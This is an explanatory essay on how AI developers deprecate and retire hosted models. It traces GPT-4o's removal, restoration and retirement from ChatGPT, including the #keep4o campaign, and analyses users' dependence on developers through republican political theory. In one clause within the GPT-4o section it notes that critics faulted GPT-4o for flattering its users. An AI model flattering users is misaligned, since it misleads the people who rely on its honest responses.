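# The retirement of AI models that people rely on, and whether it makes users dependent on developers' discretion

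## How hosted AI models are deprecated and retired

An AI model is retired when the company offering it ends access to it through a given product, on a date announced in advance. This happens often. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, retired eight of them between January and November 2026, according to its public list, *Model deprecations*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a similar list, *Deprecations*, which shows about a dozen models ending on a single day, October 23, 2026. By the time a model is retired, people usually rely on it. A company may have written software that depends on it, a researcher may be halfway through a series of experiments with it, and some users treat it as a companion.

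### Weights, hosting and names

Anyone with enough computing power and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. These hosted models run on the developer's machines, or on those of a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and users send requests and receive answers. Users never have a copy of the model, so they can't use it once the host stops running it.

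People use hosted models mainly through chat products and APIs. In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the developer decides which models appear in the menu. An API lets other companies' software send requests, each of which specifies a model by name.

Some model names refer to a snapshot, a dated and fixed version of a model. OpenAI's *chat-latest* explains that snapshots let customers lock in a version whose performance and behavior stay the same. Other names are pointers that the company can redirect. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer noticed that the name "gpt-4o" pointed to the snapshot of August 6, 2024, and asked when it had started doing so. Google Cloud offers names for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable version. A name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or a pointer. According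 to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the undated name "claude-sonnet-4-5" is a pointer, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", from the next generation, is a fixed snapshot.

### The stages of a model's life

OpenAI places every model in its API in one of three states. An active model is available and has no announced end. A deprecated model still works, but OpenAI has set its shutdown date. A model in the shutdown state no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Anthropic adds a fourth state, "legacy," between active and deprecated, for models that receive no more updates and may be deprecated later. It calls the last state "retired."

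Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired, and retirement is when the model stops being available. Companies do not always keep the two apart. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT describes models as deprecated on the day they disappeared, and Microsoft's data for customers' software uses the value "Deprecated" for a model that has already stopped working. Deprecation can also affect customers before retirement. Microsoft closes a deprecated model to new customers, and Amazon does the same once a model reaches its "legacy" stage. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* that existing customers may also lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without use, and that its price may rise in the final months.

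The official tables allow a rough calculation of how long models last. In the table below, each Claude model's starting date comes from its full name, and the release dates for OpenAI's models come from endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks when software products expire.

| Model | Start | End of access through the developer's API | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 43 months |
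| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 10, 2026 | 5 months |

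Among these models, those from 2025 had shorter lives than those from 2023 and 2024, and variants tuned for chat had the shortest lives of all. The figure for GPT-4 somewhat overstates its lifespan, since no single version lasted 43 months. OpenAI shut down the original March 2023 snapshot after three years, while the June 2023 snapshot lasted until October 2026. The snapshot's lifespan is the relevant figure for someone who needs the same behavior year after year.

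### What happens on the date

An API request to a retired model usually returns an error. Requests to a retired Claude model return 404 ("not found"), and Microsoft's cloud returns 410 ("gone"). If nobody has updated the software making the request, at least the part that relied on the model stops working.

In other cases the host substitutes a different model. When OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT in February and March 2026, existing conversations continued with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company also moved custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users tailor for particular purposes, to the closest newer equivalent. Microsoft also replaces retiring models for many business customers. On March 31, 2026, it upgraded standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1 in eight regions. Customers can switch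 off automatic upgrades, but their deployments then stop working on the retirement date.

Whether an error or a substituted model is worse depends on the use. An error is disruptive but obvious, while a substitution keeps the service running, so a business may not notice for some time that its software now handles certain cases differently.

Customers can also lose models they have fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little more on one's own examples, which adjusts its weights. The resulting version normally stays on the host's machines. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base model. This is a policy choice rather than a technical necessity, since Microsoft's schedule keeps fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until October 2027, a year after the base model's own retirement date. From January 6, 2027, existing customers of OpenAI's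 self-serve fine-tuning service will also be unable to start new training jobs. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down eight days later, so a company that relies on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will by then have no way to tune a successor through that service.

### Why the dates differ from place to place

A model can be retired on one platform and remain available on another. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, giving large organizations a few extra days. The model remains in OpenAI's API until December 11, 2026, and Microsoft is scheduled to offer it until February 6, 2027. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 on April 20, 2026, but Amazon set its last day as September 10 in the United States and most of Europe, November 13 in Seoul, Mumbai and São Paulo, and November 27 in Canada.

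Several companies run copies of a model's weights, and each decides when to stop. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates, including some inside other companies' clouds, but not to those that Amazon and Google manage. Microsoft normally sets retirement for 18 months after a model launches on its own service, and Amazon's older policy guarantees at least 12 months. As an exception, Amazon has agreed to follow OpenAI's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model.

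Retirement dates can confuse even professionals. In February 2026, a business customer asked on Microsoft's support forum for help keeping a live system from going down, and was told that the date in the news applied only to ChatGPT (Patel, 2026). The customer's system had about six more weeks. A retirement date is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the service it applies to. A model retired from one service may still be running elsewhere, and even if it isn't, its weights may not have been deleted.

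### Why developers retire models

Anthropic says it retires older models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) adds that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow "roughly linearly" with the number of models.

Handling the same number of requests with ten models takes more hardware than with two, in large part because of memory. To respond quickly, a model needs its weights in the fast memory of a GPU, the specialized chip that does the calculations, and the weights take up the same space whether a thousand people are using the model or nobody is. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs about 140 gigabytes, more than the 96 gigabytes on a single Nvidia GH200 GPU.

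Little-used models are expensive for the amount of work they do. In *C2CServe*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three weeks of records from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, covering 89 models. The median active model received no requests in 96% of the hours. A host can reserve GPUs for such a model and leave them idle most of the time, or it can load the weights when a request comes in and make the user wait.

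Better engineering can ease this trade-off. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed pooling GPUs so that many models can share them. Luo and colleagues keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than GPU memory, and stream them to the GPU as needed. In their tests, this cut the delay in starting an idle model by a factor of up to 7.1. The linear growth that Anthropic describes therefore probably reflects how companies serve models today more than any permanent limit. The cost of keeping an old Claude model available is hard to estimate, because Anthropic's statement gives no figures and the Alibaba records may not resemble the traffic of a model with devoted users.

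Developers also retire models to simplify what they offer. OpenAI attributed its April 2026 round of deprecations to reliability and to making it easier for developers to choose the right model, and it also cited declining use for an earlier round. When it retired models from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) said that most use had shifted to newer models and that retiring the old ones let it focus on improving the models most people use. Hosting costs cannot fully explain the ChatGPT retirements, since OpenAI continued to serve the same models through its API.

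Developers also cite safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they retire models as "safer and more capable models" arrive, and OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to withdraw a model faster than usual over safety, security or compliance problems. But in routine retirements, OpenAI did not cite a danger in any particular model. Most retirements appear to be decisions about how to allocate chips and staff time.

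### Outages, blocked accounts and altered models

Retirement removes a model for all users of a service, whatever they have done. Users can also lose access through an outage or an account block. An outage is temporary. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the API returns error code 503 when a model is overloaded, sometimes with a time to wait before trying again. A developer may also block a single account, for instance over a breach of its terms or an unpaid bill, which cuts that customer off from every model without affecting other users.

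Altering a model is harder to separate from retiring it, because the user can lose much the same thing. A company retires a model when it ends access under that name, and alters it when the name keeps working but the model's behavior changes. OpenAI's "chat-latest" name points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it on October 7 and November 24, 2026. Someone who preferred the October version lost it without a deprecation notice or a retirement date. In a forum post titled *Feature Request*, a user asked OpenAI for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model, arguing that published research needs a model whose behavior will not change afterward.

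Snapshots prevent most of this but not all of it. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a fixed name, but it warns that the systems around the model can change, including the filters that screen for unsafe content and the procedure that picks each word from the model's predictions. These updates occasionally cause small differences in behavior. Mistakes can have a similar effect. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how its systems encoded images, which had made two newly released models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at understanding pictures. The fix was an improvement, but customers had not chosen it, and OpenAI advised those who work with images to run their tests again.

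### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, known as open weights, so that others can download and run the model themselves. The developer can later stop offering the download or hosting the model, but it cannot recall existing copies, which continue to work.

Hosted access to an open-weight model can still end. Amazon removed Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, in July 2026, and plans to drop the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in March 2027. Customers who rented these models from Amazon can look for another host or set up their own machines to keep using the same model, but this is expensive. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes and needs the memory of nine GH200 GPUs just to load. Smaller models need far less memory.

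Users of Claude or of OpenAI's main GPT models cannot run a retired model themselves, even at great expense. The developer may well keep the weights, as Anthropic has said it will, but users have no access to them. Does building one's work, research or companionship around a hosted model therefore mean depending on the discretion of the company that controls it? If so, when is the company's power to withdraw the model justified, and what would give the people affected control over that power?

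## The removal, return and final retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days because users protested, and removed it again in February 2026 despite further protests. It plans to shut down the last versions in its API on January 14, 2027.

### Launch and first removal

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The "o" stands for "omni," because the model could handle text, images and sound. In the launch demonstration, people could interrupt the model while it was talking, and it laughed at their jokes. That day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her," the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. GPT-4o then served as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), only the original ChatGPT model had held that position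 longer. Free users could also use GPT-4o, up to a limit.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew eight older models from ChatGPT's consumer plans, including GPT-4o. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), that there was no deprecation period. According to the release notes he quotes, an account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing conversations reopened with the closest GPT-5 equivalent. The API did not change, so businesses that had built software on GPT-4o could keep using the model.

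OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to simplify ChatGPT by picking a suitable model for each request. Previously, users had a menu of similarly named models, such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, and many stayed with the default and never tried the more capable ones. VentureBeat reported that in GPT-5's first days, the component that picked the model malfunctioned and sent requests to the wrong one. Some of the early complaints about GPT-5's quality may therefore have resulted from this fault.

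Other complaints were mainly about how GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o, rather than about faults in it. One Reddit user, whom Willison quoted, accepted that GPT-5 might be better at coding and complex reasoning but relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance. The user found GPT-5 different enough in those areas to disrupt their work.

### A partial reversal

OpenAI reversed its decision within about a day. On August 8, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it." At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting to see older models. On August 12, Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

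Free users had to subscribe to get back GPT-4o, which had been the default model a week earlier. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users at the time, of whom an estimated 5 million paid, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). On those figures, more than 99% of users could no longer select GPT-4o.

Subscribers had no guarantee of how long they would keep GPT-4o either. Altman had said that usage would determine this, but not how much usage would be enough.

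### Switching models mid-conversation

The next dispute began while users could still select GPT-4o. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that a "real-time router" would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, regardless of the model the user had selected. Later that month, users noticed that another model was continuing conversations they had started with GPT-4o. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the system might "switch mid-chat" when a conversation turned to sensitive and emotional topics (Wu documents both statements).

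OpenAI presented the routing as a safety measure. In the October 3 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, it cited signs of acute distress as an example of what would trigger the routing. It also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked, so users who did not ask might not find out.

Supporters of GPT-4o, who had organized under the hashtag #keep4o, objected that they were paying for one model and receiving another. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) also alleged that any personal language could trigger a switch, even without signs of distress. It cited only an unidentified "independent technical analysis", which is weak evidence. Still, Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" covers much more than acute distress. People who used GPT-4o mainly for emotional conversations could therefore lose it in those conversations, even though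 its name remained in the menu.

OpenAI's public signals about GPT-4o's future were mixed that autumn. According to the campaign, Altman said in a livestream on October 29 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o." On November 6, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts on X as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, but later deleted the post. The same month, OpenAI told developers that it would remove "chatgpt-4o-latest," the API name for the version then used in ChatGPT, in February 2026. VentureBeat wrote that the notice raised questions about how long GPT-4o would last in consumer products. An OpenAI spokesperson responded at the time, according to the campaign, that there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

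### The second removal

About two months later, on January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. That gave subscribers 15 days' notice.

In the announcement, OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth." It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers were. Because these improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, OpenAI said it would retire the model and concentrate on those most people used. It acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some users.

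On this account, GPT-4o's return was a transition period that would end once newer models offered what people liked about it. Many of its supporters thought the newer models still did not. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for the retirement, although critics had long faulted GPT-4o for flattering its users and several families had sued the company over the model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary chats on February 13. Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept it until April 3, but only inside custom GPTs, according to the company. ChatGPT's voice and image features continued because they ran on related but separate models.

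### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI did not say what the 0.1% was a percentage of, so estimates of the number of people affected differ. The phrase "each day" suggests a percentage of daily users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, read it this way and calculated about 100,000 people from an estimated 100 million daily users. The #keep4o campaign calculated 800,000 because it assumed the percentage was of ChatGPT's whole user base, about 800 million people.

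| Possible denominator | Approximate size | 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers, August 2025 (SiliconANGLE) | 5 million | 5,000 |
| Daily users (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Weekly users, August 2025 (SiliconANGLE) | 700 million | 700,000 |
| All users (#keep4o movement) | 800 million | 800,000 |

Even if daily users are the right denominator, 100,000 is probably too low. Every weekly user of ChatGPT uses it on at least one day, so a service with 700 million weekly users must average at least 100 million a day. The average would be that low only if nobody came back on a second day, so the actual daily number was probably well above 100 million, and the number of people choosing GPT-4o well above 100,000. A daily count also misses people who used the model every few days.

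The larger problem is that most of the people counted in the percentage were free users, who could not have chosen GPT-4o because they had lost access to it the previous August. The share was almost certainly higher among people who could choose it. If ChatGPT still had about 5 million subscribers, 100,000 people would be 2% of them and 800,000 would be 16%. These percentages are rough because the subscriber figure was several months old by then.

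Subscribers also had to make an effort to stay with GPT-4o. In February 2026 a petition titled *Save GPT-4o* complained that ChatGPT had for months been switching people to GPT-5 models, forcing them to switch back by hand, and called this "forced migration." OpenAI did not explain whether its usage figure included conversations that started with GPT-4o before the router moved them to another model.

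The figure supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4o accounted for very little of ChatGPT's use by January 2026. But it is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, because OpenAI's decisions about the default model, the paid plans and the router reduced the number who used it.

### The end of the API versions

The January announcement did not affect the API, so some users could get around the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that people were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o at home, using the API and training them on the original model's output. This took some technical skill and did not necessarily bring back the GPT-4o they knew.

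OpenAI had updated the model in ChatGPT several times, and API users could reach the updated version only as "chatgpt-4o-latest". The company removed that name on February 17, 2026, four days after it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In March 2025 it had said it planned to bring its latest improvements to a dated snapshot, but according to Wu, it had not released one as of August 2026. The newest fixed snapshot was from November 2024. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o in 2025 could therefore get only an older version, even if they paid for API access and set it up themselves.

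Older versions of GPT-4o are also being retired. The original snapshot, "gpt-4o-2024-05-13," was one of seventeen model names due to be shut down on October 23, 2026, according to *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026). *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), a Brazilian report published four days after the shutdown date, confirmed that the shutdowns had gone ahead.

Two snapshots of GPT-4o remain, from August and November 2024. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down both on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all of them. Home-made versions that send requests to GPT-4o will stop working on the shutdown date. Some customers may be able to keep using the models for longer, because OpenAI invites developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity past that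 date, but this is of little use to someone who just wants to chat with GPT-4o.

### The campaign after February 2026

The #keep4o campaign was still active in October 2026, eight months after the model left ChatGPT. That month, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) traced the campaign's history in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The campaign's largest petition dates from April 2025, before the first removal, and asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. It passed 20,000 signatures after the January announcement and had 23,930 by October 11, 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026, although a small number of committed people could have written many of them.

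The campaigners' demands changed as their options narrowed. In August 2025 they wanted the model back, and in September they wanted OpenAI to stop substituting other models for it. After OpenAI announced the second removal, some began asking for the model's weights. The *Save GPT-4o* petition proposed releasing them under a license for noncommercial research. A press release of February 10 called for restored access, open text-only weights and a signed apology, and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on the day of the retirement. When Altman appeared on a live podcast that month, a host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not address the retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more."

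OpenAI did not change the date in response. On February 28, more than thirty people held a vigil outside its headquarters in San Francisco. They brought hundreds of paper cranes and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life.

In late July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organization, asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, which is newer than any of the fixed snapshots. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its August 2024 safety report. That report predates the March 2025 version, so it is limited evidence about that version's risks. The coalition also asked OpenAI to promise at least not to delete the weights if it was not ready to decide. On October 7 a longtime supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed a general policy of archiving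 retired models by releasing their weights, without the training data or methods. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests.

Far fewer people appear to support open weights than support bringing the model back. The *Save GPT-4o* petition had 472 signatures in October, about one for every fifty on the older petition. The older petition had a ten-month head start and more publicity, which explains part of the gap. Open weights would also be less useful to most signers, who would need someone else to run the model for them.

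### Developments since November 2026

Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's pages as of November 26, still lists January 14 as the shutdown date for both remaining GPT-4o snapshots. However, OpenAI has brought its cutoff for new fine-tuning jobs forward from January 6, 2027, to December 15, 2026.

OpenAI has given ChatGPT users more warning of some later retirements. In May 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, compared with 15 for GPT-4o. Protests have continued with newer models. In November, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that some of the model's users complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse, and that one described the change as "painful."

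## Dependence on discretion and the republican idea of domination

Republican political theory, named after the Roman republic rather than the American party, holds that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over their choices, even if that power goes unused. ChatGPT subscribers may have been unfree in this sense during the months when they could still choose GPT-4o, although they mostly had what they wanted.

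### The kindly master

The standard modern statement of the idea is *Republicanism* (1997), by the philosopher Philip Pettit. It defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will. Pettit contrasts this with freedom as non-interference, the more familiar view that people are free as long as others leave them alone. Isaiah Berlin made that view famous in the 20th century.

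The usual example is a slave whose master is kind. The law lets the master whip the slave for any reason or none, but this master almost never interferes. If freedom is non-interference, the slave is largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that, on the same view, this slave would be freer than the slaves of a cruel master, and a slave who learned to avoid punishment by reading the master's moods would grow freer over time. Republicans accept that these slaves are better off but deny that they are freer, because each still has a master.

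Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, builds on Berlin's comparison of a free choice to a set of open doors. All the doors must be open, including those the person does not want to use, because otherwise prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut them. Someone who walks through a door only because the doorkeeper allows it is under the doorkeeper's "standby" control. Pettit's modern examples include an employer, either a person or a company, that can fire staff at will, so on this theory companies can dominate people.

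Interference can also leave a person's freedom intact. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes someone who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to return it at once, that is interference, but on the owner's terms. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) explains that the friend does reduce the owner's freedom by keeping the key out of spite, or even out of concern for the owner's health. The router that moved ChatGPT users off GPT-4o in emotional conversations is a similar case. A user who had asked for the switch in advance would have controlled it, but OpenAI introduced it for everyone, so even the users it protected did not control it.

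### Which choices matter

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts four things as interference: removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Ending access to a model looks like removing an option, although the developer's ownership of the model complicates this.

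Many people have some power of this kind over others, and Pettit does not object to all of it equally. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, associating with others and entering contracts. Which choices count changes with technology and culture. A society protects these liberties well enough when people can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer, a standard Pettit calls the eyeball test.

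Access to a particular chatbot is unlikely to be a basic liberty in itself. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit distinguishes broad liberties, such as communicating what one thinks, from narrower ones that follow from them, such as conveying a specific message. Choosing GPT-4o would be a narrow liberty under a broader one, such as choosing how to work. Someone who can switch to a similar model keeps the broader liberty, but someone whose work depends on one model may lose it. So it is easier to show that a developer dominates a particular choice than that it dominates the person.

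The basic liberties must also be choices that everyone can exercise at the same time. A right to keep any model running forever would probably fail this test, because models compete for the same chips. A right to reasonable notice, or to a say in the decision to retire a model, would not have this problem.

### Lovett's three conditions

The political theorist Frank Lovett offers a more detailed test in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). One party dominates another when the weaker party depends on the relationship, the stronger party has more power, and the stronger party can use that power arbitrarily. All three conditions are matters of degree.

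Lovett measures dependency by exit cost, so people who are able to leave can still be dependent if they would lose an unreasonable amount by leaving. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, explains why exit costs matter with two examples from a discussion of the philosopher Christopher McCammon's work. A store clerk who refuses to sell someone candy has little power over the customer, who can go elsewhere or do without. A drug dealer who refuses to sell to an addict has a great deal of power, although both sellers have done the same thing. A casual chatbot user is in much the same position as the candy customer, but a company that has built its software around one model may have far more to lose.

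An individual subscriber has far less power than OpenAI, which can withdraw a model from everyone, while the subscriber can only withhold $20 a month. Large customers have more leverage. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae gives a reason to think that inequality need not be a separate condition for domination. If two parties had equal power over each other, each could deter the other by threatening to retaliate, so it is hard to see how either's power could be arbitrary.

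### Two readings of "arbitrary"

Power can be both predictable and arbitrary. A slave who can predict the master's behavior is still subject to the master's power, and a developer that retires its models on a regular timetable may still be able to change it at will.

Pettit does not use "arbitrary" to mean unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), however, includes injustice in the "basic idea" of domination that it attributes to most theorists. On that definition, critics of AI developers would have to show that the developers' power was unjust before they could call it domination, so they could not use the domination to explain the injustice.

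Republican theorists disagree about what makes power non-arbitrary. Lovett holds that effective rules, procedures or goals must constrain it, and that these must be known to everyone concerned and continue to hold when circumstances change. Pettit holds that the people affected must control it, directly or indirectly. He now prefers "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary" because it is clearer.

The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same policy. Suppose a law required developers to retire every model exactly twelve months after release. Developers would have no arbitrary power over retirement in Lovett's sense, since they would have no choice about it. But users would still lose each model after a year, and unless they had a share in making the law, they would have no control over the loss.

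If a developer had to hold a binding vote of its users before retiring each model, users as a group would have control in Pettit's sense. But the few people still attached to an old model could easily lose to a majority that wanted faster new ones.

Discretion can be compatible with both readings. The US Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, wide discretion over monetary policy, but the bank must answer for how it pursues the goals Congress set. The argument about AI models concerns a stronger kind, in which the company does not have to answer to the people affected.

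### The argument about retired models

Applied to hosted models, the republican argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some users would face high costs if they had to leave a hosted model for the best available alternative.
2. The developer can end access to the model, and ending it would interfere with those users' choices.
3. Nothing those users can enforce constrains the developer's decision.
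4. Those users therefore depend on the developer's discretion, even while the model stays available.

The conclusion applies only to users who would find it hard to leave, so it can be true of a few thousand people without being true of hundreds of millions of others. It also doesn't settle whether the developer does anything wrong by retiring a model.

Premise 1 depends mainly on evidence about what people lose when a model disappears. People also dispute whether it matters more that users can leave a particular developer or that they can do without hosted models altogether. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even when workers can easily leave any particular firm. Similarly, a user might switch easily from OpenAI to Anthropic and find that Anthropic has the same power over its own models. The analogy is imperfect because most adults need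 an income and few need a hosted AI model. But a business whose competitors all use such models may not be able to do without one.

Premise 2 depends on what counts as interference. Pettit's definition includes removing an option. The philosopher Niko Kolodny defines interference more narrowly, as invading someone's body or property or leaving them with worse choices than they are entitled to. If users are not entitled to a model, a company that withdraws it does not interfere with them in Kolodny's sense.

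Premise 3 concerns promises, contracts, laws and the pressure users can apply. The 2003 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes a dominated person as having no "come-back" against a decision, whether through force, the law or mutual friends. The constraint therefore does not have to be legal. Pettit (2026) accepts that social norms, or the prospect of losing others' esteem, can sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful. Fear of a public backlash could in principle restrain a developer too, but users would need to be able to rely on it.

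Someone could accept the whole argument and still think the dependence worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the example of parents, who have a good deal of arbitrary power over their children in relationships that are usually very valuable. Republican freedom is one good among several, and maximizing it here would destroy family life, but the law still improved children's position by giving them rights. Similarly, users may gain a great deal from a hosted model that they could never run themselves, and still have reason to want limits on how the developer can retire it.

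### Does only the probability of interference matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that depending on someone's discretion takes away any freedom beyond what the risk of interference already does. On their view, another party's power to interfere matters to the extent that the party is likely to use it. Masters are dangerous because they often use their power, but the power of a master who was almost certain never to interfere would take away very little of the slave's freedom. The objection dates back at least to William Paley in 1785. It implies that "non-domination" is an obscure name for security against interference.

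Pettit (2026) replies that a person under someone's power has two reasons for concern. One is the likelihood of interference, which varies with the powerful party's mood. The other is the power itself, which remains however unlikely its use. People can often make interference less likely by flattering those in charge, but Pettit denies that this can make them free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the republican aim is to reduce the master's power rather than improve the master's character.

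In October 2025 Altman reportedly said that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, but the company soon changed its plans. If subscribers had good reason to believe his assurance, then on Carter and Kramer's view it made them more secure, and to that extent freer. On the republican view it did not change their position, because OpenAI could still change its plans.

For hosted models, though, the disagreement matters less in practice than in theory. Developers retire models so often that anyone who needs a particular one for years is insecure on either view.

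The two sides differ more over remedies. Suppose one developer has always kept its models available for five years but has no obligation to, while another has signed contracts guaranteeing five years. If early retirement is equally unlikely in both cases, Carter and Kramer have no reason to think the second developer's customers are freer. Republicans think they are, because they can enforce the guarantee. A contract would usually make early retirement less likely too, so both sides would often support having one.

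### Could some group always dominate?

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible because some group could always dominate any individual. In his example of three masters and one slave, no master alone is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are.

In one version of the example, one master is ready to interfere and the other two refuse. The slave depends on the goodwill of those two, since interference would follow if either changed their mind. In another version, all three masters are benevolent. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, because the slave would still be sensible to stay on their good side and only the masters' own attitudes hold them back. By Pettit's standards, that is not enough to prevent domination.

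The same reasoning applies to anyone whose neighbors could join forces against them. The state can protect that person, but then the state itself has power over them. If the people are strong enough to restrain the state, they are also strong enough to dominate any one person.

If Simpson is right, users learn very little from the argument about AI models, because they would depend on the discretion of every group that might combine against them as well as on OpenAI's. The binding vote described above would not help, since it would give the majority of users power over the minority.

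Pettit replies that what an existing agent can do is different from what might happen if people combined to form a new one. In his view, a group has the power to interfere only if its members know that they can act together. Suppose someone walks into a café full of hostile racists. The customers dominate that person if each knows that the others would support an attempt to throw the person out. If they do not know this, domination is possible but does not yet exist. Kolodny, who raises an objection similar to Simpson's, answers that ignorance is hardly an external constraint and that the group's members are likely to discover their power. Pettit accepts that they may, but thinks this shows only that domination is likely to arise later.

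This reply works better for companies than for crowds. OpenAI is already an organized agent with a procedure for retiring models, and it knows it can use that procedure. If many independent hosts offer an open-weight model, they might all drop it in the same month, but no single agent can make that decision. Pettit's distinction explains why OpenAI's users depend on its discretion, while users of the open-weight model face only a risk of losing it.

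The reply does not solve the problem of the binding vote, because the voters would be an organized group. Pettit's answer for the state is that citizens must control it together and that their control must also protect each of them individually. For AI models, this would mean combining a vote with some guarantee for the minority, such as a minimum notice period that the majority could not remove.

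### Domination or inferiority?

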